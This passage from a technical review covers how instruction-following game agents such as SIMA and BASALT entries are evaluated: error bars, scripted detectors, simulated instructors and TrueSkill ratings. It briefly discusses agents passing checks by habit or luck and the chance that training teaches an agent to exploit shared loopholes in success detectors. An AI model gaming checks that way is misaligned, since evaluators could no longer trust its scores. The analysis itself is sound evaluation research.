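$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1600}{1+9\times 0.5} \approx 291, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{291}} \approx 0.027$$

The standard error is about 2.7 points, more than twice the first figure. Other values of $\rho$ give the following results.

| Within-scenario correlation | Effective number of trials | Standard error at 70% success |
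|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1.1 points |
| 0.2 | 571 | 1.9 points |
| 0.5 | 291 | 2.7 points |
| 0.8 | 195 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 160 | 3.6 points |

DeepMind calculated its published error bars as if every continuation were independent, so they are too narrow for predicting how an agent would handle new requests of the same sort. They are slightly too wide for predicting how much the score would move if the same agent ran the same 160 scenarios again, because the difficulty of the scenarios is then fixed. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the standard error for such a rerun is about 0.8 points.

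The correction matters most for the category scores. Each category has ten scenarios and 100 continuations, which amount to about 18 effective trials. At 70% success, the standard error is nearly 11 points, so the agent's true success rate for that kind of request could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A category breakdown can reveal a blind agent, but it is too imprecise to reliably detect a five-point difference.

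Running more continuations of the same scenarios reduces the standard error only slightly. Under the same assumption, twenty continuations of each scenario instead of ten would double the raters' work and lower the overall standard error only from 2.7 points to 2.6. Using 320 scenarios with five continuations each would lower it to 2.0 without adding videos to rate, but would require finding another 160 scenarios. These figures don't account for the fact that researchers chose the scenarios by hand.

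Comparing two agents on the same scenarios recovers some of the lost precision. If agents A and B each have a standard error of 2.7 points and face unrelated sets of requests, the standard error of the difference between them is about 3.8 points. When they share scenarios, a hard scenario tends to pull down both scores, and much of that effect cancels when one subtracts them. With $r$ as the correlation between the two agents' scores across scenarios, the standard error of the difference is

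$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If $r$ is 0.6, also an assumption, the standard error is 2.4 points. A six-point lead would then be 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.6, making it fairly good evidence rather than a hint. The standard error falls less if the agents have different strengths, for example if one is good at questions and the other at building towers.

An analyst with the raw results doesn't have to guess $\rho$ or $r$. She can take the difference between the two agents' success rates in each scenario, average the 160 differences, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of 160 to get the standard error of that average. Live evaluation doesn't allow this, because instructors don't give two agents the same request in the same room.

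### Saved games and rebuilt missions

More recent tests keep the fixed starting point but usually drop the replayed conversation. The tests in *SIMA 2* start from saved checkpoints that don't appear in the agent's training data, each with a written instruction. Where no program can check the result, five raters judge each video. This method works in commercial games because it needs only a save file and a screen recording. But with no earlier conversation, the instruction can't refer back to anything, as "bring me the other one" does. Some of the automatically checked tests give several instructions in a row, each appearing only after the agent has finished the one before. This avoids the fixed schedule that made "do two things in a row" unusable in 2020.

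Another approach is to rebuild the game. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) used walkthrough videos to break 75 story missions from *Grand Theft Auto V* into smaller tasks, then reconstructed 103 of these tasks in a separate 3D engine that they control. Each has a set starting state, an instruction, a budget and programmed conditions for success and failure. By default the world pauses while the model computes its next action, so slow models can take part, as they can in the STS. On these tasks and 47 aiming tasks made from still images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best model score, 70.9%, compared with 89.8% for people.

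The drawback is that the agent no longer plays the real game. The researchers adapted routes to the streets they had available and added surfaces to climb where a task needed them. They found that training a smaller model on generated walking tasks raised its success in the original game from 15% to 23%, so the recreated setting and the original game have something in common. However, the goals come from the mission scripts, not from an instructor with unstated wishes that the agent could get wrong.

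Generated worlds could eventually supply endless new scenarios. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model, turns a text description or an opening image into a 3D environment that an agent can move around in. The SIMA 2 team has let its agent practise and improve in such worlds, and has assessed its navigation there qualitatively. To replace a recorded scenario, a generated world would have to give every agent the same starting state and respond the same way to the same actions.

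### Simulated instructors

DeepMind's researchers proposed in 2022 that a trained agent could replace the instructor after the takeover point and respond to whatever the solver did. Others have since built similar tests, mostly outside games. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated humanoid robot on 164 service tasks, most of them about guiding a visitor around a building. A language model plays the visitor. The scene, the goals and the visitor's possible types of action are fixed in advance, but the visitor's words depend on what the robot has done. The visitor can ask follow-up questions, and in 15 cases interrupts the robot on its way somewhere and later asks it to resume.

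This tests behaviour that a motionless instructor can't. The visitor's goals are also written down before the episode begins, so nobody has to reconstruct them, as they would with a human instructor. But a designer wrote these goals, and they are probably tidier than those of a person who hasn't quite decided what she wants. The test is also less uniform, because the visitor will say different things to two robots that behave differently, and one may have an easier conversation.

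A simulated instructor also needs information about what the agent has encountered. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a Gemini model plays the owner of a household robot and answers the robot's questions. The model receives information about the house as object codes, while the robot receives only camera images, so at first the model could not tell which objects the robot had come across. The researchers added a running text description to keep the two in sync. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) keeps the exchange much shorter by allowing its *Minecraft* agent only one question when a request lacks a necessary detail.

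The recent test most similar to the STS is *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), which tests software agents on tasks such as customer service. It restores the state just after an agent has made a mistake and has different models continue from there. If the task includes a user, a simulated user generates new responses to each model. The test has 129 checkpoints and 5,760 continuations, so the warning about counting continuations also applies here.

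Starting from a mistake tests a case that the STS omits, since its agents always continue from a competent human's history. It also showed that scoring only the final task can miss the original error. In one of the three software environments, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed had left that error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. A Playhouse version could begin with the lamp already on the floor and the wrong cup in the agent's hand.

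## What can scripted success detectors see, and can an agent pass them without following the instruction?

Scripted detectors check the game's state, on-screen text, pixels or the agent's key presses. Unlike replayed scenarios, they don't need people to watch videos, so they can score thousands of attempts overnight by the same rule. But the rule is only its author's guess at what an instructor would accept, and an agent may satisfy it by accident or by doing what it usually does regardless of the instruction.

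### Checks on the game's state

The most dependable detectors read the positions of objects directly from the simulator. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* uses six "scripted probe tasks" in the Playroom, the forerunner of the Playhouse. After a delay of up to ten seconds, software rather than a human instructor gives an instruction in a fixed form, such as "Lift an X", and checks the simulator until the agent passes, fails or runs out of time. The researchers typically ran each agent for 1,000 episodes per task.

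| Task | What counts as a pass | People | Best agent | Plain imitation | No language | No images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go near an object | Agent comes within 1 m in 30 seconds | 84% | 69% | 35% | 19% | 17% |
| Lift an object | Object rises above 1 m, and the agent has picked up no wrong object | 93% | 79% | 13% | 4% | 0% |
| Put one object near another | The two are within 1 m at any moment | 65% | 37% | 14% | 12% | 2% |
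| Name a colour | Reply is on a list of accepted answers | 73% | 57% | 18% | 4% | 14% |
| Say whether an object exists | Correct yes or no | 80% | 72% | 59% | 3% | 56% |
| Count objects | Correct number | 85% | 28% | 27% | 2% | 28% |

The plain imitation agent learned only by copying recorded players. The last two columns show versions of it that received no language or no images.

People passed the "near" task only 65% of the time, although they can hardly have misunderstood it. They got no feedback during play on whether the code had accepted their attempts, and their sense of when they had finished didn't always match the programmed rule. Someone who leaves a ball 1.2 metres from a bed may reasonably think it is near the bed, but the detector scores the attempt as zero. The rule is also too lenient, because the two objects need to be close for only a moment, so an agent passes if it carries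 the ball past the bed on its way to the window.

*SIMA 2* applies game-state checks to *Minecraft* through MineDojo, a collection of tasks with written instructions. MineDojo runs on Malmo, a research platform that gives outside software access to the game. The SIMA 2 team chose 50 of MineDojo's programmatic tasks, covering mining, crafting and combat, and ran each from 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, while the first SIMA agent did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. People who had played other video games but never *Minecraft* passed about 19% of their first attempts on 16 of the tasks.

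It is easy to verify that a player has a block of dirt, but harder to tell whether the player dug it up because of the instruction. Dirt is everywhere in *Minecraft*, and spiders often come to the player, so an agent that swings at whatever is in front of it might pass both of the tasks that SIMA 1 passed.

### A detector for "lift the cube"

Lifting seems an easy thing to check, but *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* uses it to show why programmed rewards need constant refinement. Someone has to decide how high counts as lifted, and whether the height should depend on the object. An invented detector along the lines of the Playroom rule might look like this:

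```
lift_cube(threshold, time_limit):
    start = height of cube when the instruction arrives
    repeat every step until time_limit:
        if agent holds any object other than the cube:
            return FAIL
        if agent holds the cube
           and height of cube - start > threshold:
            return PASS
    return FAIL
```

The table below applies the detector to six invented attempts, with three possible thresholds. The second column gives the verdict a typical instructor would probably reach, and bold marks the detector's mistakes.

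| Attempt | Instructor | 5 cm | 30 cm | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drags the cube along the floor, and it bounces 8 cm over the edge of a rug | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Catches the cube while reaching for the door, swings it up 40 cm and drops it | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |
| Raises the cube 25 cm and holds it steady | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| Raises the cube 80 cm and holds it steady | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
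| Raises the cube 1.2 m and knocks over a lamp with it | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** |
| Picks up a ball, puts it back, then raises the cube 1.2 m | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |

Every threshold gets four of the six attempts wrong. At 5 cm, three of the mistakes are wrong passes and one is a wrong failure, while at 1 m, one is a wrong pass and three are wrong failures. These attempts were chosen to be difficult for the detector, so they can't be used to estimate how often a real detector errs. Moving the threshold can replace one kind of mistake with another, and no threshold helps with the lamp or the ball.

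Requiring the agent to hold the cube up for two seconds would stop a bounce or an accidental swing from passing. But measuring height from the floor would let a cube on a high shelf pass as soon as the agent gripped it. A threshold of one metre, which is modest for a toy, would also be strange for an armchair.

The choice of threshold can also change which agent looks better. A high threshold favours an agent that flings objects over one that lifts them gently. Researchers who save the cube's height at every step can rescore the same attempts at several thresholds and check whether the ranking changes. If it does, the detector is too crude to show which agent is better.

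### Reading the screen and the keys

Most commercial games don't give outside software this kind of access, so detectors have to rely on the screen image and the agent's own controls. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns text in an image into searchable characters. Abi Raad and colleagues used it mainly in *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, which show on-screen text for many events. Their OCR tasks include "mine carbon" and "open the exosuit menu" in *No Man's Sky*, and "collect raspberries" and "cook food" in *Valheim*.

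On-screen text can misrepresent what the agent did. Suppose a detector for "collect wood" searches the screen for the word "wood". If the game labels whatever the player is looking at, the detector will pass an agent that only glances at a log. The programmer could search for the full pick-up message instead, or also require the agent to press the pick-up key. The SIMA team sometimes combined text with key presses.

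SIMA 2's detectors can also check pixel colours, which helps in games that display little text. For example, a program could compare the corner of the screen that shows the selected tool with a stored picture of a hammer. A match would show that the hammer was selected, but not that the agent had used it.

A detector can check some very short instructions from key presses alone. The SIMA team showed its agent a still image from a game with an instruction such as "jump" and checked whether it pressed the right key. The test is quick because it doesn't require loading the game. But it checks only the key press, so an agent under a low ceiling would pass even if it couldn't leave the ground. The team found such tests useful as an early signal but unreliable for predicting success on longer tasks.

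### Requests without a detector

A game usually has no message that shows whether an agent has marked a spot with a pile of rocks or tried to leap across a chasm when asked, two examples from Abi Raad and colleagues. In a research environment, a programmer could read the position of every rock but would still have to define a pile. Questions are hard to check for a similar reason, since one like "What are you looking at right now" has too many good answers to list.

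Scripted suites therefore favour events that game designers chose to announce, such as collecting a resource or opening a menu. For the tasks that people would judge, the SIMA team instead started from common English verbs and verbs that came up during play, which produced requests like "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay". An agent could do well at collecting carbon and opening menus but fail at requests like this one, and a suite made up only of OCR tasks wouldn't reveal that failure.

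The 2024 SIMA evaluation had 1,485 tasks in seven environments, covering nine categories of skill. Detectors read the game's state in the three research environments, and the team used OCR and human raters in the four commercial games.

Scoring methods differ between environments, so a gap in results may partly reflect how the tasks were scored. SIMA did better in the Playhouse and in WorldLab, a research environment built around simple physics, than in the commercial games. But it did relatively poorly in Construction Lab, where agents join blocks together and detectors also read the game's state. So game-state checks don't guarantee a high score, and task difficulty probably matters more than the scoring method.

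For SIMA 2, the team greatly expanded the automatic part of the suite, often tenfold or more for the checks that read the screen and key presses.

| Environment | Game state | Screen and keys | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction Lab, Playhouse, WorldLab | Yes | No | No |
| *Minecraft*, through MineDojo | Yes | No | No |
| *Goat Simulator 3*, *Hydroneer*, *No Man's Sky*, *Satisfactory*, *Valheim*, *Wobbly Life* | No | Yes | Yes |
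| *Space Engineers*, *ASKA* | No | Yes | No |

In the six games that use both human raters and scripted detectors, the raters can judge instructions that the detectors can't. In *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played, the success rate covers only outcomes that a program could recognise from the screen or the agent's key presses.

### Telling intention from accident

A detector that checks only whether the right event happens will eventually pass an agent that tries everything. If the instruction is to lift one of four objects on a table, an agent that picks up each in turn will succeed, given enough time. SIMA's research environments prevent this by including distractor objects in many tasks and failing the agent as soon as it interacts with one. In this example, that would reduce the agent's chance of passing to one in four.

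The Playroom scores suggest how much such a rule can matter. An agent fails the lifting task if it picks up a wrong object, and the version without language passed only 4% of the time, compared with 79% for the best agent. The "near" task has no such penalty, and the version without language scored 12% and the plain imitation agent 14%, which is too close to show that the imitation agent was using the words. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the missing penalty may not fully explain the difference.

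SIMA's researchers also tested whether the agent would switch goals when they interrupted it with a new instruction. An agent carrying out a familiar routine would tend to finish it, so passing this test requires noticing that the instruction has changed. This matters because players may change their minds during a game.

*SIMA 2* describes three further changes, all to automatic checks. The first is that, for suitable tasks, the expected text must stay on the screen for several seconds. Under the old rule, an agent could pass by flicking through every menu, because the right one would appear briefly. Staying on the right menu is better evidence that the agent meant to open it, though an agent that happened to get stuck there would also pass.

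In some tasks, the detector also limits how many actions the agent may take after completing the instruction. This tests whether the agent recognises that it has finished. Stopping also makes it easier to give the agent another instruction. But the limit doesn't suit every request. Someone who says "gather wood" because she wants to build a house would probably be glad if the agent continued after the first log.

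*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) distinguishes completing a task in a simulated 3D environment from the agent's decision to end the attempt. The agent sees only what is visible from its position and is instructed not to report success just because a scene looks right. It can finish the task without noticing, or stop confidently with the task unfinished. A plain success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that finished without noticing from one that knew it had finished, while SIMA 2's stillness rule would fail the agent that didn't notice, because it carried on.

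SIMA 2's enlarged suite also has many more chained tasks, which give several instructions in a row and require the agent to complete every step. If the steps were independent, an agent that passed each one 80% of the time would complete a chain of three about 51% of the time, while an agent that passed each one by luck 11% of the time would complete about one chain in 750. Chains therefore make lucky passes rare, but they also lower the scores of competent agents. The tasks were slightly different for the human players used for comparison, who received all the steps at once and had to carry them out in order.

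These changes lowered SIMA 1's scores although the agent hadn't changed, so its published success rates from 2024 can't be compared with SIMA 2's from 2025. The team reran SIMA 1 on the new suite, and SIMA 2's success rate was roughly twice as high.

Part of that improvement could come from learning to satisfy detectors. SIMA 2's training included examples of staying still after finishing a task and reinforcement learning on tasks with programmed checks. If the training checks and the test checks share a loophole, training could teach the agent to use it. But SIMA 2 also roughly doubled SIMA 1's score on the tasks that people judged, so loopholes probably don't explain most of the gain. The results from *ASKA* and MineDojo also help test this explanation, because the team kept both out of this stage of training.

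Time limits also make an agent less likely to pass by chance. Some of SIMA 2's tasks allow only three seconds. Experienced players often ran out of time on the suite, sometimes because they weren't paying attention at the start or because the connection lagged, and they did better without the limits. So a failure on a three-second task is weak evidence that the player misunderstood the request.

### What an agent can pass by habit

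An agent that imitates people learns what they usually do in a given place. If it is in front of a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, it may cut the carrot because recorded players did so. A detector for "cut the carrot on the cutting board" will pass the agent even if it ignored the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues use this example to argue that a test should offer several plausible things to do, and ideally give different instructions from the same starting state.

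For instance, a researcher could start the agent in that kitchen four times, asking it to cut the carrot, pick up the knife and hold it, carry the board to the sink, or leave the room. Suppose the detector judges the first thing the agent does, so that no single attempt could satisfy two of the instructions. An agent that can't read them will behave in the same way, on average, whichever one it receives. Its chances of passing the four tasks can therefore add up to no more than 1. With $m$ such instructions, and $P_i$ as the chance that an agent without language passes instruction $i$,

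$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P_i \le \frac{1}{m}$$

An agent that acts on habit and ignores the instruction can't average more than 25% in the kitchen. That limit disappears if the detector lets an agent satisfy the fourth instruction by cutting the carrot and then walking out, so this design depends on strict rules about irrelevant actions.

Researchers can also measure habit directly with a no-language baseline, an agent trained and tested without instructions, which has learned to act using only what it sees. Testing the ordinary agent with a blank instruction would avoid training a second agent, but the ordinary agent was never trained with blank instructions and might freeze, which would make habit look weaker than it is.

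SIMA's no-language baseline did far worse than the full agent in the 2024 evaluation, by a margin too large to be chance. This is good evidence that the full agent used its instructions and that most of the tasks required them. But the baseline estimates what one agent could pass by habit. A better imitator might learn stronger habits and pass more tasks without instructions.

Habit also affects agents that do read the instruction. The SIMA team reduced its influence with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the agent computes a raw score for every possible action twice, once with the instruction and once without. It then moves the scores further in the direction that the instruction had already moved them:

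$$s_{\text{guided}} = s_{\text{with}} + \lambda\,(s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}})$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the instruction is to leave the kitchen. With the instruction, cutting the carrot scores 2.0 and walking to the door scores 1.8, so the agent is slightly more likely to cut the carrot. Without the instruction, cutting scores 2.0 and walking scores 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 1, cutting stays at 2.0 and walking rises to 3.1, so the agent will probably leave. On the scripted tasks in the three research environments, SIMA did noticeably worse without this guidance, though it still beat the no-language baseline.

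The clearest comparison comes from a separate set of *No Man's Sky* tasks, ranging from "walk forward" to "use the analysis visor to identify new animals", which were judged by human raters instead of detectors. SIMA passed 34%, the no-language baseline 11%, and expert human players 60%. The experts scored low partly because of the rule against irrelevant first actions. One expert apparently failed "recharge the mining beam" for opening the starship's menu first.

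SIMA scored 34%, a substantial 23 points above the baseline's 11%. But the baseline's score is about a third of SIMA's, so a fair number of SIMA's passes may have been on instructions an agent can pass without reading, such as walking forward. If habit can achieve 11% under these rules and experts can achieve 60%, SIMA had covered a little under half the distance between those scores.

Hiding the images instead of the words shows what an agent can pass by guessing. The Playhouse agent without vision did fairly well on questions, and the older Playroom scores show how. On the probe task that asked whether an object existed, about half the answers were yes. An agent without vision got 56% right, and the plain imitation agent, which could see, got 59%. On counting, the agent without vision scored 28%, the same as the best agent. The most common answers were zero, one and two, so the best agent's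 score is no evidence that it counted anything.

A simple correction measures how much of the remaining room for improvement an agent has used. If $S$ is its score and $G$ is the score of an agent that can only guess, the corrected score is

$$\frac{S-G}{1-G}$$

On the existence questions, this gives 36% for the best agent, 7% for the plain imitation agent and 55% for people. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reported the ordinary pass rate and left a penalty for guessing to future work.

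The SIMA 2 team in effect ran the reverse test, giving the automatic tasks to Gemini models that understood the instructions but had no training on SIMA's gameplay. The smaller model passed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger one 7.0%. Understanding the instructions is therefore not enough to pass most of these tasks, but the result doesn't show how many an agent could pass by habit.

### Conditions that nobody typed

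Together, the controls can show that an agent's behaviour depends on the instruction, which is necessary but not sufficient for following intent. Two agents might both understand "set the cup down near me" and put a cup within reach, but one walks around the lamp in the doorway while the other knocks it over every time. A detector that checks only the distance between the cup and the instructor gives both a perfect score. Both also beat the no-language baseline by the same margin, and both would correctly switch to a book if the instructor asked for one instead.

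Detectors already enforce some conditions that people rarely state. The distractor rule checks that the agent doesn't pick up anything else first, and the stillness rule checks that it stops when it's done. But a researcher chose these conditions in advance and applied them to everyone, including instructors who don't care about them.

A programmer can add more conditions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test AI models that handle images and text, describes a measure called goal-condition success, which divides a task into required changes, such as the mug being clean and in the coffee maker, and reports the proportion achieved. The cup request could have four conditions: the cup is white, it is on the table, it is within reach, and the lamp is still standing. An agent that met only the first three would score 75%. This partial score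 is more informative than a pass, but only if someone thought to include the lamp and decided that it should count as much as the cup.

The survey also describes success weighted by path length, which rewards agents for taking direct routes. The usual formula is

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $p_i$ is the length of the route the agent took. Most people would rather not wait while an agent wanders around, so this captures something they want but seldom say. It can also work against them. If the direct route to the instructor is 6 metres and knocks over the lamp, while the careful route is 9 metres, the careless agent scores 1 and the careful one scores 0.67.

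In a research environment, the detector could instead compare the whole room before and after the attempt and fail the agent for any change that the task didn't require. This would catch a change to the lamp even if nobody had predicted it. But it would also fail an agent for opening a door or moving a chair out of the way, unless the programmer had listed those changes as acceptable.

Researchers could test unstated conditions more directly by reversing the kitchen test, which keeps the room the same and changes the instruction. They would keep the instruction the same and change the situation. In one version, the instructor has just been looking at the white cup and says "bring me the cup". In the other, she has been looking at the red one. The detector would accept a different cup in each version, so an agent that attended only to the words would average no more than 50% across the two,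 even if it understood every word. Because a glance isn't always a hint, the researchers would first have to ask people which cup they would expect in each version.

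## What do pairwise ratings such as TrueSkill tell us?

Pairwise ratings rely on the fact that a programmer who can't define "a pile of rocks" can still say which of two piles is better. The rater doesn't have to decide how good is good enough, so a strict rater and a lenient one may well make the same choice. Pairwise ratings can also separate two agents that both fail or both succeed, which a pass-or-fail verdict can't.

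### Four tasks without a reward function

The main example for game agents is MineRL BASALT, a pair of research competitions held in *Minecraft* in 2021 and 2022. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan, in which the organisers described four tasks in English, supplied recordings of people doing them, and gave no reward function.

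In the first task, the agent starts on a plain and has to find a natural cave within three minutes, without digging down to reach one. In the second, it starts in the mountains with a bucket of water and has to make a beautiful waterfall and photograph it. *Minecraft* has no camera, so in 2021 the agent threw a snowball to mark when it took the picture. In 2022 it pressed Escape, which ended the episode, and its last view counted as the photograph. The third task is to build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it. The fourth is to build a house in the style of the village and then turn slowly to show it off. The agent must not harm the village in either of the last two tasks.

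A program with access to the game's state could count the animals in a pen. It would have more trouble judging whether something is "beautiful" or whether a house fits the style of a village, especially since the organisers preferred houses that differed slightly from the existing ones.

In BASALT, the developers rather than the agents read and interpreted these descriptions, and each team submitted a separate agent for every task. A BASALT rating therefore measures how well developers turned a written request into behaviour, not whether an agent can follow a new instruction. The same way of judging would also work for agents that can follow new instructions.

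### What a rater does

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published in *BEDD* the 2022 judgments and the form that raters filled in. The software picked a task at random and showed two videos side by side. Both came from the same world seed, the number from which *Minecraft* generates its landscape, so the two agents started in the same place.

The rater read the task description and answered direct questions about each player, such as whether it had created a waterfall. The rater then compared the players. For the waterfall task, this meant judging which player moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human. Finally, the rater chose the better player overall, or a draw, and wrote at least 100 characters to justify the choice.

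The software chose the pair of agents whose match was expected to reduce the uncertainty in the ratings most. This usually means pairing agents that have similar ratings or few previous matches, because we learn little when an expert beats an agent that presses random keys.

### How TrueSkill works

The BASALT organisers computed ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live. They treated each agent as a player and each rater's choice as the result of a game. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes the model.

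TrueSkill assumes that each agent $i$ has a skill $s_i$ that nobody can observe directly. It represents what is known about that skill as a normal distribution, whose mean $\mu_i$ is the best estimate of the skill and whose standard deviation $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty in that estimate.

An agent doesn't perform equally well every time. Its performance $p_i$ in one match varies around its skill with a fixed standard deviation $\beta$:

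$$s_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2), \qquad p_i \sim \mathcal{N}(s_i, \beta^2)$$

In BASALT, this noise has to cover both the agent's luck and the rater's mood. Agent A wins if its performance exceeds B's by more than a draw margin $\varepsilon$. If the two performances differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, the match is a draw. For two agents of equal skill, the chance of a draw is

$$P(\text{draw}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right) - 1$$

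where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Researchers can work backwards from the observed share of draws to a suitable margin.

After a match, TrueSkill revises both beliefs. Let $w$ stand for the winner and $l$ for the loser, and define

$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{c}, \qquad e = \frac{\varepsilon}{c}$$

Here $c$ combines all the uncertainty in the match, and $t$ is the winner's advantage before the match, measured in units of $c$. The means then change as follows:

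$$\mu_w \leftarrow \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,V, \qquad \mu_l \leftarrow \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,V$$

and each agent's uncertainty shrinks:

$$\sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \sigma_i^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}\,W\right)$$

The quantities $V$ and $W$ depend on how surprising the result was. With $\varphi$ as the height of the standard normal curve, a win gives

$$V = \frac{\varphi(t-e)}{\Phi(t-e)}, \qquad W = V\,(V + t - e)$$

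If the favourite wins easily, both are close to zero and little changes. If the underdog wins, both are larger. For a draw, either agent can take the label $w$, and the formulas become

$$V = \frac{\varphi(e+t) - \varphi(e-t)}{\Phi(e-t) - \Phi(-e-t)}, \qquad W = V^2 + \frac{(e-t)\,\varphi(e-t) + (e+t)\,\varphi(e+t)}{\Phi(e-t) - \Phi(-e-t)}$$

A draw pulls the two means together, because $V$ is negative when $w$ had the higher rating.

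After a match, the exact belief about a player's skill is no longer a normal distribution, so TrueSkill replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The Xbox version also adds a little uncertainty before every match, because human players improve or get out of practice. This step is unnecessary for rating submitted agents, which don't change between matches.

### One match, worked through

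By default, a new player has a mean of 25 and a deviation of 8.33, and the performance noise $\beta$ is 4.17. Suppose that two new agents meet and that draws can't happen, so that $\varepsilon = 0$. Then

$$c = \sqrt{2(4.17)^2 + 2(8.33)^2} \approx 13.2, \qquad t = 0, \qquad V = \frac{0.399}{0.5} \approx 0.798, \qquad W \approx 0.637$$

Each mean changes by $(69.4/13.2)\times 0.798 \approx 4.2$, so the winner's rises to about 29.2 and the loser's falls to about 20.8. Each variance is multiplied by $1 - 0.4\times 0.637 \approx 0.745$, so both standard deviations fall from 8.33 to about 7.2.

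Suppose the winner then plays a third, new agent. If the newcomer loses, as expected from the ratings, its rating falls by 3.3 points to 21.7. If it wins, its rating rises by 5.7 points to 30.7. Its opponent's rating drops by only 4.2 points because it was already a little more certain, so the points gained and lost in a match needn't be equal.

A gap in ratings is easiest to read as a chance of winning. According to the documentation for trueskill, a free Python version of the system, a player whose rating is one $\beta$ higher wins about 76% of the time. With the default settings, $\beta$ is about 4.2 points.

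Xbox leaderboards show $\mu - 3\sigma$ instead of the mean, so that nobody reaches the top after a few lucky games. After the first match above, the winner's displayed rating would be about 7.6 and the loser's slightly below zero. The BASALT leaderboards ranked agents by mean rating alone, with no penalty for uncertainty.

### Does it matter which rating system researchers use?

Elo, the system familiar from chess, keeps one number for each player. In its common form, the chance that A beats B depends on their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

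$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A \leftarrow R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

$S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. $K$ scales the rating change. With $K$ at 24, beating an equally rated opponent adds 12 points to a player's rating, whether that player has played one game or a thousand.

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same kind of curve but fits every result at once. It gives each agent a strength $\theta$, such that

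$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

and then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If A beats B in 60 of 100 matches, the estimated difference in strength is $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$.

In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues give several reasons for choosing TrueSkill over Elo, including that TrueSkill can handle comparisons of more than two agents at a time. The 2022 form always showed two videos, so this feature went unused.

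A second reason is that TrueSkill estimates the uncertainty in its ratings, which helps in choosing informative pairs. This is an advantage over Elo, which gives no such estimate, but not over Bradley–Terry, for which standard errors are easy to compute. In the example of 60 wins in 100, the standard error is $\sqrt{1/60 + 1/40} \approx 0.20$, so the lead is about two standard errors.

The third reason is that a new agent's rating moves quickly at first. According to Microsoft, TrueSkill needs at least 12 games per player to estimate skill in two-player matches, and perhaps three times as many in practice. Agents in the 2022 evaluation averaged 80 to 108 appearances per task, which is more than enough for any of these systems. Speed is more useful to a researcher who later adds one agent to the published pool and can collect only a few dozen comparisons.

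Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill against Elo on games from the trial version of *Halo 2*. In one-on-one matches, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%, hardly a difference. When each system was tested on the games that the other rated closest, TrueSkill was wrong 31% of the time and Elo 41%. But those results come from a large population of people, many with only a few games each, whereas BASALT had 17 agents that never changed.

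For agents like these, fitting all the results together avoids a drawback of TrueSkill, which processes matches one at a time and approximates after each, so its final ratings depend slightly on the order of the matches. But TrueSkill is better at handling an agent that never loses, because its prior keeps the agent's rating finite, whereas plain Bradley–Terry gives the agent infinite strength. This could easily matter in a pool that contains human experts.

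*BEDD* also compares TrueSkill with judging each agent separately, and argues that it is hard to give a calibrated score to an attempt that only partly completes the task. This is probably the best reason to use any pairwise method. But the paper goes too far in listing separate judgments as unable to provide uncertainty estimates. A success rate has a standard error, and two success rates are comparable if the tasks and judges were the same.

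### The 2022 results

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the second competition. Teams could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play *Minecraft* from video, so most agents could at least move around. After discarding 417 poor answers, the organisers had 3,049 comparisons from 65 online workers. The 17 agents were entries from 13 teams, the organisers' imitation baseline, an agent that acted at random, and two human experts.

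To combine the tasks, the organisers normalised each task's ratings and averaged them. If $x$ is an agent's mean rating on a task, and $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of those ratings across the agents, the normalised score is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - m}{\max(d, 1)}$$

The minimum of 1 in the denominator stops tiny differences from growing into large ones on a task where all the agents behave alike.

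| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
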